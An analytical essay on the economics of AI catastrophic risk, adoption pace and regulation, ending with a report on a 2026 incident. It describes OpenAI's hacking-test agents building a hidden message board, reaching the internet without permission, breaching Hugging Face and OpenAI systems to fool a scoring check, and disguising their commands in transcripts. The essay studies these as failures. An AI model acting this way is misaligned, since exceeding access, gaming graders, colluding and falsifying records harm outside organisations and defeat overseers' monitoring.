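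Longer lives change the answer because their value doesn't run into this ceiling. A rich person may gain little from another car but can still benefit from another year of life. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both change life expectancy. In his model, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more even if nobody gets richer, and that alone would justify an extinction risk of up to 25 per cent.

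For anyone who thinks γ is 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk rests mostly on medicine and very little on wealth, so it matters whether getting the medicine requires the dangerous kind of AI. Jones notes that researchers already use AI for protein folding and drug discovery. If such tools could halve the death rate without any risk of extinction, only the further benefits of a more powerful system would count in its favour.

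Jones also acknowledges that his approach treats the certain death of 10 per cent of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify a lower limit on acceptable risk. The survivors of the first disaster could rebuild, so his model leaves out much of the difference between a recoverable and an unrecoverable failure.

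### Counting the people who die during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. People who die while others wait for a safer system lose their chance to benefit.

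In his simplest calculation, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. A launch with a probability x of killing everybody at once would still raise average life expectancy if 1,400 × (1 − x) is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

Like the gambler's average, this figure includes a very large prize that people would almost certainly not win, since at a risk of 97 per cent everyone dies in 97 cases out of 100. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he also tries models in which each extra year of life counts for less than the one before. But the discount he uses, taken from health economics research, is mild and would lower the 97 per cent only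 to about 93. The length of the new lives makes a bigger difference, since the limit would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added just 20 years.

Bostrom then supposes that people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay lowers the risk, but about 2.5 per cent of the people now alive die during that year. If researchers could cut the risk by a tenth every year, his formula implies that people should launch once it falls below about 19 per cent. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would lose an 81 per cent chance of a very long life, which roughly cancels the benefit. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, people should wait a little over nine years.

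He adds that people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, at least if life after the launch is no better than life today. Researchers may learn fastest once they have a finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

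In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper expected people to quote its calculations informally as a reason to speed up, despite its disclaimers. In a reply, apparently Bostrom's, the writer says he would not argue that the paper's ethical stance is the correct one, but thinks it could be part of a more complex view.

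That stance counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the timing from the perspective of future generations as well, but left that for later work.

Counting future people can reverse the result. Suppose that waiting 100 years would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, and 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Nearly all of today's 8 billion people would die during the delay, but the lower risk would save an average of 100 billion future lives, more than 12 times the number of people alive now. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile on this view. Someone who rejects the view can answer that people who never exist aren't harmed by it.

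Caring about future generations does not always favour caution. When Jones gave the distant future more weight, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk for a singularity fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too.

This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could wait for a safer system and then get the same medicine, later generations would still live long lives, and only the people who died during the delay would miss out. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while people can still make it safer.

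### When the worst cases dominate

The calculations so far use a single figure for the probability of ruin. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) concluded in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that when people are deeply unsure how bad things could get, extremely unlikely outcomes can matter more than everything else in a cost-benefit calculation.

Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, which adds 10 deaths to the annual average. Suppose also that disasters ten times as large are only five times as rare. Then disasters that kill 10,000 people add 20 deaths a year, those that kill 100,000 add 40, and the figure keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in size. A disaster that kills a billion people has only about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of happening each year, but it adds 640 deaths, slightly more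 than all the smaller disasters combined. An analyst who ignored it as too improbable would miss about half the expected deaths.

A probability distribution has a "fat tail" when probabilities fall slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Adult height has a thin tail, because the proportion of people at each height falls so fast that tailors don't need to plan for customers three metres tall.

Weitzman argued that ignorance makes the tails of a probability distribution fatter. People have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited number of observations, and if they allow for having underestimated the variation, they must assign a higher probability to extreme outcomes. They learn mostly about common outcomes from further observations, because they rarely or never see extreme ones.

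In Weitzman's model, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The harm from extreme outcomes then grows faster than their probability shrinks, and the value of protecting even a little future consumption becomes infinite. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman did not think people should spend an infinite amount on anything. Economists can avoid an infinite answer by setting a limit on how bad the worst case could be, but the answer then depends largely on that limit. For example, Weitzman considers a 0.5 per cent chance that a catastrophe ends all life, and values survival at 1,000 times each person's consumption. On these assumptions, people should give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to prevent it. If survival is valued at 100 times consumption, the same formula gives 33 per cent. Nobody knows how to measure which value is right.

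Weitzman was writing about global warming, which he considered a more serious threat than the other possible disasters he listed, including "runaway computer systems". But his point about evidence also applies to AI. Companies have learned a great deal from millions of ordinary chatbot errors, but mainly about other ordinary errors.

He also admitted that his theorem doesn't show how cautious to be. Taken literally, it might "freeze all progress", and remedies can have fat tails of their own. He gave the example of cooling the planet artificially, which might have terrible side effects. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might too. Bostrom worries that governments would need a powerful control apparatus to enforce one, which could move the world towards totalitarianism.

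In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus replied that the dismal theorem requires very strong assumptions, including that wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, he argued, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were less than one in a trillion trillion. Societies don't behave like that, and he thought it more realistic to treat the worst outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

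The theorem also requires a very fat tail. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, many caused by wars and swings in commodity prices. Such falls were common, but severe ones were rare enough that the theorem would apply only if people were much more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

He suggested a practical test that avoids the infinity. Suppose officials are deciding how far from a geological fault people may build. They first plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000. If the safe distance soon stops changing, they can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it settles only slowly, the rare earthquakes matter but ordinary analysis still works. The dismal theorem applies when the distance never settles.

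Nordhaus found no good evidence that climate change was such a case. He still urged economists to consider extreme events carefully, with examples ranging from financial meltdowns to "robotic enslavement". He concluded in his published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

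His objection to infinite losses is convincing, but his historical data is less useful for AI. Every country in it could still get trade and aid from the rest of the world, and the data contains no case of human extinction. A finite loss can also outweigh the benefits. In the worked example, where all the values are finite, a risk of unrecoverable loss of only 0.2 per cent a period is enough to make AI a bad choice.

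Unlimited benefits cause the same problem as unlimited losses. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less, wellbeing has no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing and prefers higher values of γ. Someone who rejects Weitzman's infinite losses as unrealistic should be equally suspicious of infinite benefits.

### Does anyone know the probabilities?

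Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such calculations lack a sound basis for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they know the physics and can observe the orbits. For AI there are no past extinctions to count and no comparable theory. That leaves expert opinion, and nobody can check how accurate experts are about events that have never happened.

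In the worked example, AI is a good choice if the unrecoverable risk is 0.1 per cent a period but a bad one if it is 0.2 per cent, so the estimate would have to be very precise. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the risk was below 0.16 per cent, people would have to survive about 1,870 periods without ruin. Even then, they would learn little if they replaced the AI systems every few months. If one expert put the risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 0.2 per cent, there might be no evidence to show which was right.

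Uncertainty about the chance of extinction is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that it is exactly 10 per cent and builds a policy on that figure. But the uncertainty doesn't show that the chance is small. Weitzman complained that economists often set small, uncertain probabilities to zero, which he considered arbitrary.

The objection therefore undermines optimistic calculations as well. Anyone who says that AI's expected benefits outweigh its risks is claiming that the risk of ruin is below some limit, and needs evidence for this as much as a pessimist needs evidence that the risk is above it. Estimates of the benefits also lack direct evidence, since nobody has observed an economy in which AI produced growth of 10 per cent a year, or a person who lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent depends entirely on a medical revolution whose probability is also unknown, so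 the exact risk may still matter even though the limit is so high.

Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid part of this problem because they don't rely on an expected-value calculation, and the resilience they recommend would help whether the risk is large or small. But their wariness of restrictions still affects how much risk people face. If a government declines to restrict AI because nobody can estimate the danger, companies will keep releasing it, and people will be exposed to the danger whatever its size.

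Decisions have to be made before people know more about the danger, and the two sides disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. One side wants critics to show that the danger is real before governments interfere, and the other wants companies to show that it is small before they continue. A calculation can't settle this, and those above leave out both the value of keeping the choice open and whether the people at risk have agreed to it.

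Calculations can still show what someone must believe to defend a decision. Anyone who accepts the worked example's assumptions and wants to go ahead with AI must believe that the unrecoverable risk is below 0.16 per cent a period, or that AI would remove some other danger. Calculations can also help people compare safety measures. In the same example, cutting the unrecoverable risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth about as much as preventing a quarter of the recoverable disasters. People could make that comparison with only a rough idea of the total risk, though they would still need evidence that the measure reduced it.

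## How fast should AI be adopted while its harms are still being discovered?

A government that doubts whether AI is safe can wait, or start small, and decide again when people know more. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where they asked when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards.

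Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop an area of land now or wait until a second period, when people would know more about its value. Development can't be undone, so developing now gives up the chance to decide with that knowledge. Planners should therefore subtract the value of that chance from the expected benefits of developing now, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Suppose a country is considering letting an AI system run its welfare offices (the case and its numbers are invented). The system has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, which would bring 10 units of benefit per period, and a 40 per cent chance of having a hidden fault, which would leave the country 12 units worse off per period. The expected gain is 1.2 units per period, or 2.4 over two periods if the country adopts the system at once and can never go back.

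That is better than nothing, but suppose researchers will find out by the start of the second period whether the fault exists. If the country waits, it gains nothing in the first period and adopts the system in the second only if the fault doesn't exist. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 10, or 6.

Waiting loses its advantage if the country can withdraw a faulty system. It can then adopt at once, expect 1.2 in the first period, and still expect 6 in the second. Waiting is also a poor choice if people can discover the fault only by using the system, because a country that waited would have learned nothing about it by the second period.

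| Can the country go back? | Where does the information come from? | Adopt at once | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | It arrives anyway | 2.4 | 6 |
| Yes | It arrives anyway | 7.2 | 6 |
| No | Only from use | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Yes | Only from use | 7.2 | 1.2 |

Economists who have studied the pace of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they start from different rows of this table.

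### Delay can be irreversible too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied option value to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that when regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. The amount should depend on how much they could lose as well as on whether the loss is irreversible.

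Sunstein also pointed out that precautions can be irreversible. A country that cuts greenhouse gas emissions cannot recover the money it spends on new power stations and factories if the climate turns out to be less sensitive than scientists feared. People who die waiting for a treatment are also a permanent loss, which is why Bostrom counts the deaths during a delay. In the example, waiting is better than irreversible adoption by 3.6 units. If one period's delay did more permanent harm than that, the country should adopt at once, even though it could never reverse the decision.

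Delaying AI by a year loses that year's benefits, including any lives the technology would have saved, but an unrecoverable failure loses the benefits of every later year as well. Sunstein thought worst cases deserve special precautions, partly because politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now and help people only in the distant future.

### If time alone reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), analyses a case close to the one in the first row of the table. Each sector of a model economy can use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, in which case it eventually causes a disaster. The disaster damages every sector using the technology, and some of them cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is dangerous, but people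 grow more confident that it is safe with each year that passes without a disaster.

The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and in the others as confidence grows. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. In one numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the disaster happens after 20 years on average. The disaster does damage worth between one and five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of these sectors cannot stop using it. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year.

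Acemoglu and Lensman compared a new technology that improves by 2.6 per cent a year with one that improves by 3.8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years for the first and almost 60 for the second. The table, calculated from their formula, shows how the two adoption paths cross.

| Year | Remaining chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should have adopted it, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
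|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. They assume that damage is proportional to the technology's power, so a sector that is stuck with a harmful system suffers more as the system improves. Suppose such a sector loses 1 unit in the first year, and people discount the future at 4 per cent a year, the rate in the example. If the loss grows by 2.6 per cent a year, it adds up to 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 units. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, it adds up to 500. Faster growth also makes a short delay less harmful, because most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future and people will still receive them.

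The size of this effect depends heavily on the numbers chosen, because 3.8 is very close to 4. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, faster growth would double the loss from being stuck instead of multiplying it by seven. The result also holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when the damage is smaller, faster growth can be a reason to adopt sooner. And if more capable systems were easier to control, damage might not grow in step with capability.

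The model's most important assumption is that people learn about the technology's harms at the same speed whether every sector uses it or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this mainly for simplicity, though they also think people could gradually recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is used everywhere. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn but might also increase the risk.

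### If people learn only by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, presents a model in which people discover a harm only if somebody uses the technology, and are more likely to discover it the more widely they use the technology. If they can also withdraw the technology, the prospect of learning becomes a reason to adopt it faster.

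The chance to learn from a trial and then stop can justify running it even when people expect the technology to do more harm than good. Suppose the chance of a fault in the welfare system is 50 per cent instead of 40. The country then loses an average of 1 unit in the first period. But it has an even chance of finding that the system is sound and gaining 10 units in the second period, and it can drop the system otherwise. Its expected gain over both periods is 4 units, so it should go ahead. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment has the same structure, in which the knowledge gained justifies the early losses.

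The conclusion is much weaker if adoption is irreversible. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of society that uses the technology. On that assumption, and with the original 40 per cent chance of a fault, a country that could not go back should start the system in just under two thirds of its offices. It would expect to gain 3.1 units, compared with 2.4 if it started everywhere, so the possibility of learning slows its adoption. If the chance of a fault were 50 per cent, the country should still run a limited trial, but it would expect to gain only about 0.04 units.

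Gans calls the alternative to learning from use "lab learning". It works well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many medicines do, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Researchers cannot easily find out in a laboratory whether students will stop studying once AI can write their essays, or how a new social media algorithm will change the behaviour of people who use it for years. They might therefore learn very little about such harms from a long wait.

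Better ways of repairing damage can replace some of this learning. If the country could reduce the harm from a faulty system from 12 units a period to 2, it would lose much less by keeping the system without knowing about the fault, and would have less reason to hurry to find it. People who favour resilience can therefore consistently support a slower rollout.

Gans mostly has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The argument works for these harms if they stop, or at least stop growing, once people withdraw the technology. It fails for a system that prevents people from withdrawing it. A country that discovers this fault by using the system can no longer choose the better option in the second period, and all the value of learning came from having that choice.

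### Testing on a few people first

Limited use of an AI system can reveal harms before the system is fully adopted. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that the best policy has two stages. A regulator first decides whether the danger is uncertain enough to require a test. If not, the developer may release the system to everyone. Otherwise, the developer may offer it only to a limited number of people as a test, after which the regulator either allows a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

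Guerreiro and colleagues quote Altman's view that the "only way to appropriately address" AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". They agree that people learn about AI's harms by using it, but in their model the first users provide the most information. With one plausible choice of numbers, if a test on 10,000 people is certain to produce the information, a test on 2,500 has a 50 per cent chance of doing so and a test on 100 has a 10 per cent chance. The regulator can therefore get much of the knowledge while exposing only a small part of the population.

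Economists often recommend a tax instead, so that companies pay for the harm they do to others. Guerreiro and colleagues explain why this is not enough when companies are more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a company would earn $50 million from a system that might do $1 billion of harm. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 10 per cent, so the expected harm is $100 million. The company thinks the chance is 1 per cent. If the government promises to make it pay for any damage, the company expects to pay only $10 million and releases the system.

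The government could charge the tax in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. This can stop a release that the government considers harmful, because it can tax away all the revenue. But it doesn't produce the right amount of testing. At any tax rate, an optimistic company will test on more people than a worried one, so a single rate cannot suit both. The government could set a separate rate for each company if it knew what the company believed, but companies would then have a reason to exaggerate their worries to pay less.

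A limit on the number of test users avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what the company believes. A tax could have the same effect if it confiscated the revenue of any company that chose the wrong number of users, but such a tax would amount to a user limit.

The policy is the best one given what the regulator believes. If the companies are right and the regulator is too fearful, the public will wait unnecessarily for a harmless product. In the model, the harm from a test is also proportional to the number of people in it. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but a system that could design a virus might endanger everyone even with only 100 users.

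Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator can reverse a release. If it can't, they conclude that it should allow or forbid each system at the start. This seems too strict where only the test is irreversible, because a small test is worth running if it reveals enough and does little damage. If a trial in 1 per cent of welfare offices were certain to reveal the fault, a country that could never close those offices could still expect 5.96 units, almost as much as if it had learned of the fault without a trial.

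### Speed limits and deadlines

People usually learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear however many people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale back down. The company may know more than its regulator, and it cares too little about harm to society or captures too much of the gain.

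Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator cap how much the company may expand in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let a company go from one million users to two million this quarter, then decide on the next increase after seeing the results. The company pays no penalty for staying under the cap and gets no reward for reaching it.

The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo compare policies by how well they do in the worst case. They prove that no other policy has a better worst case than this cap. The cap prevents the company from expanding any faster. If the company chooses to go more slowly despite its bias towards expansion, it must have a reason to fear bad news, and society benefits from its restraint. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one that a regulator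 would never later want to replace, at least when the technology has a limited number of possible sizes.

The guarantee is only that society will do at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, using only its own knowledge. If the regulator knows very little, that may not be good. The model also includes only one company and gives no figure for how fast AI should expand.

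*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) puts numbers on a slower pace, though they rest on guesses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied a regulator who wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control, will never exceed about 1 per cent a month. The regulator also wants to promise that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. Whether anyone can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research produces per month, which nobody has measured.

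Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, so the regulator can allow 30. Without better protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers would need to halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's best guess about their productivity, this would take at least 17 months with all of a laboratory's computing power. If they were only half as productive, they would need more than 34 months, which exceeds the 30 allowed, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

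Under Gan's main policy, a laboratory that slows down should delay at the start. It puts all its computing power into safety research for some months, then follows the same development path it would have followed at full speed. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its capacity for work on stronger models, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research.

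This policy can keep both promises even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan's best guess. At the lowest productivity at which the policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's best guess, the laboratory can keep both promises by pausing for seven and a half months, which would lose about 4 per cent of the five-year value.

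The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't a measurement. Even the remaining 8 per cent is above 4.9 per cent, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model when growth is 10 per cent and γ is 2. If the risk stayed at the ceiling of 1 per cent a month for all 30 months, the total would be about 26 per cent.

Gan argues that slowing AI development may not be enough to reduce the danger. He separates the risk of having a model in use, which grows every month, from the risk of creating a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is. If a model carries a 0.5 per cent risk for each month of use, and its developers take 36 months over the next advance instead of 18, the cumulative risk from using it rises from about 9 to 16 per cent, while the advance itself is as dangerous as before. The extra time makes people safer only if they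 use it to improve their protection.

### Would competing companies choose a good pace?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies generally adopt AI too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, social media may be the first sector to adopt AI when it should be the last, if AI-generated disinformation is profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy.

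A uniform tax can delay adoption, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators could also ban the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until they are more confident that it is safe. Combining the ban with the tax generally works better than using either alone.

Competition to be first creates a further problem. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a danger to everybody, including the winner, would not make every competitor cautious. He analysed two rivals racing to build AGI, where the winner gains overwhelming power, the loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever caused it.

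Suppose the prize is worth 50 to the winner, each rival would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the first deployment has a 10 per cent chance of causing one. A rival that deploys first can expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −55. If it waits and the other deploys, it can expect −100, so deploying is better by 45. If each rival would lose 10,000 instead, the figures are −955 and −1,000, and deploying is still better by 45, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever rival deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

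The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the rival will deploy no matter what. If the rival might wait too, waiting might prevent the catastrophe altogether, and the case for waiting is much stronger when the catastrophe is larger. For a loss of 1,000, waiting is better if the chance that the rival also waits is above 45 per cent. For a loss of 10,000, a chance above 4.5 per cent is enough.

Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful result, in which both sides can keep to a safe pace if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. He says the results differ because they studied the choice before a race begins, while he studied a race already under way. But a race that has begun can still slow down if each side can check what the other is doing. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, which is hard to explain if every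 delay means losing everything.

The result also holds only if both rivals are equally dangerous. Suppose that when one waits, the other has more time for testing, which reduces the risk from 10 to 9 per cent. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, that one-point difference is enough to stop the risks from cancelling out. Waiting now has an expected value of −900 instead of −1,000, which is better than the −955 from deploying.

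Finally, the loser has to get almost nothing. This may be true of a race for military dominance, but it isn't true of today's market, where several companies sell models of similar ability. If second place were worth 40, the advantage of deploying first would shrink from 45 to 9.

Tan's remedies would change these differences. A legal agreement to share the prize would reduce the reason to be first. The law could also make developers liable for the harm to both sides. In the example, liability for a catastrophe that costs each side 1,000 would add 200 to the expected cost of deploying, making waiting the better choice. But if the developer could pay only 300 before going bankrupt, liability would add only 30, and the developer would still deploy.

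An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to collect damages. Tan replies that developers cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so liability for survivable failures would make them more careful about both kinds. This argument is reasonable, but it works only if the developer has enough money for the threat of liability to matter.

### Slow steps that can be undone and slow steps that cannot

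Suppose one city hands all its traffic lights to an AI system overnight, but keeps the old controllers and the staff who know how to run them. Another city replaces 5 per cent of its traffic engineers with AI each year and scraps their equipment. The first city could reverse its decision in an afternoon, but after 20 years the second would have no engineers or equipment to go back to, even though it adopted AI more gradually.

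Gans's argument for moving quickly applies only to the first city, and only if a failure on the first night would not be too severe. The second city needs the caution that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, in which officials approve each step only after seeing what the last one did. The city gains little from going slowly if it replaces its engineers on a fixed timetable regardless of the results. It also gains little if a fault would take 15 years to show up, because three quarters of the engineers would be gone by then.

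Even the first city will lose the ability to go back unless somebody pays to maintain the old controllers and keep the staff in practice. A government that justifies rapid adoption by saying it can always go back should include that expense in the cost of adoption.

None of this supports deploying a system to find out whether it would take permanent control. Releasing it to a few users first would be no safer if it could escape with only those users, so people would have to learn about that danger from weaker systems, laboratory tests and safety research.

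## Do smaller AI disasters make larger ones less likely?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of a leading AI company told him that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell repeated the remark at a summit in India and explained that such a disaster "would get governments to regulate".

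Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes the executive more fully. The executive did not expect governments to step in until such a disaster happened, and he expected "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" later if they never did.

The remark is second-hand, and Russell does not name the executive in either account, so nobody can check the wording or ask the executive what he meant. Russell does not welcome a disaster. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the news agency AFP that governments commit a "total dereliction of duty" if they let companies gamble with everyone's lives. In India, he asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk in advance.

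On numbers alone, the executive's view is easy to defend if a disaster makes human extinction even slightly less likely. A disaster that killed 4,000 people, the most deaths the Chernobyl Forum expected from that accident, would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of all 8 billion people dying by more than 1 in 2 million. But a disaster might not lower that chance, and might raise it if a frightened government moved AI development into secret military projects. The executive also compared a disaster only with a future in which governments never act, and not with one in which they act before any disaster happens.

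A smaller AI disaster could make larger ones less likely by creating the political will to regulate, or by giving engineers a failure to study. Politicians respond to deaths and wreckage, even when nobody knows the cause. Engineers can learn a great deal from a harmless failure if they have good records of it, but few voters will hear about it. Political will can also lead to the wrong policy, as it did after Chernobyl, when the retreat from nuclear power probably did more harm than the radiation.

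### From a failure to a safer system

A warning shot is a limited AI failure that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it. For a failure to work this way, people have to notice it, find its cause, tell others who face the same risk, and convince them that it matters. Someone then has to correct the cause in a way that prevents larger failures as well as repeats of the same one.

An accident does not by itself make anyone safer. If each of these six steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all six would succeed only about 26 per cent of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, and people who miss one failure may get another chance when the next one happens.

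Several AI systems broke into outside organisations in 2026. Public accounts describe copied data, misused accounts and weeks of repair work, but no deaths. The incidents are therefore evidence about whether people learn from AI failures, but they provide almost none on whether society could withstand a catastrophe.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

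OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal service, and some used it as a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents joined the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

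The agents used login details left exposed on the internet and previously unknown flaws. OpenAI found that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

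Some of the tasks were impossible, though the test's designers hadn't realised it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden string by a shortcut. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

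### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem for weeks. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the alarm to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

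California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the company took this activity to be part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The mistake is understandable because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses. It could happen in any test of a dangerous ability.

On 4 July the agents used the software service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It then repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. The repair erased the message board, but the people in charge of the response did not know the board existed. The next day, the agents built another one by a different method.

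OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another alarm led it to stolen login details that Hugging Face recognised. It told the public a day later.

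The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the failure before the developer understood it. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and a small hospital might not have noticed anything.

### Tracing the cause

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at its offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July. It could also remove confidential information from their report, although METR says it marked any removal that affected its conclusions. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

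Some of the evidence was also false. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents made it look as though they were running one command while running another. These fakes were small, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. But investigators rely on the same transcripts, so a system that faked more of them could mislead an inquiry.

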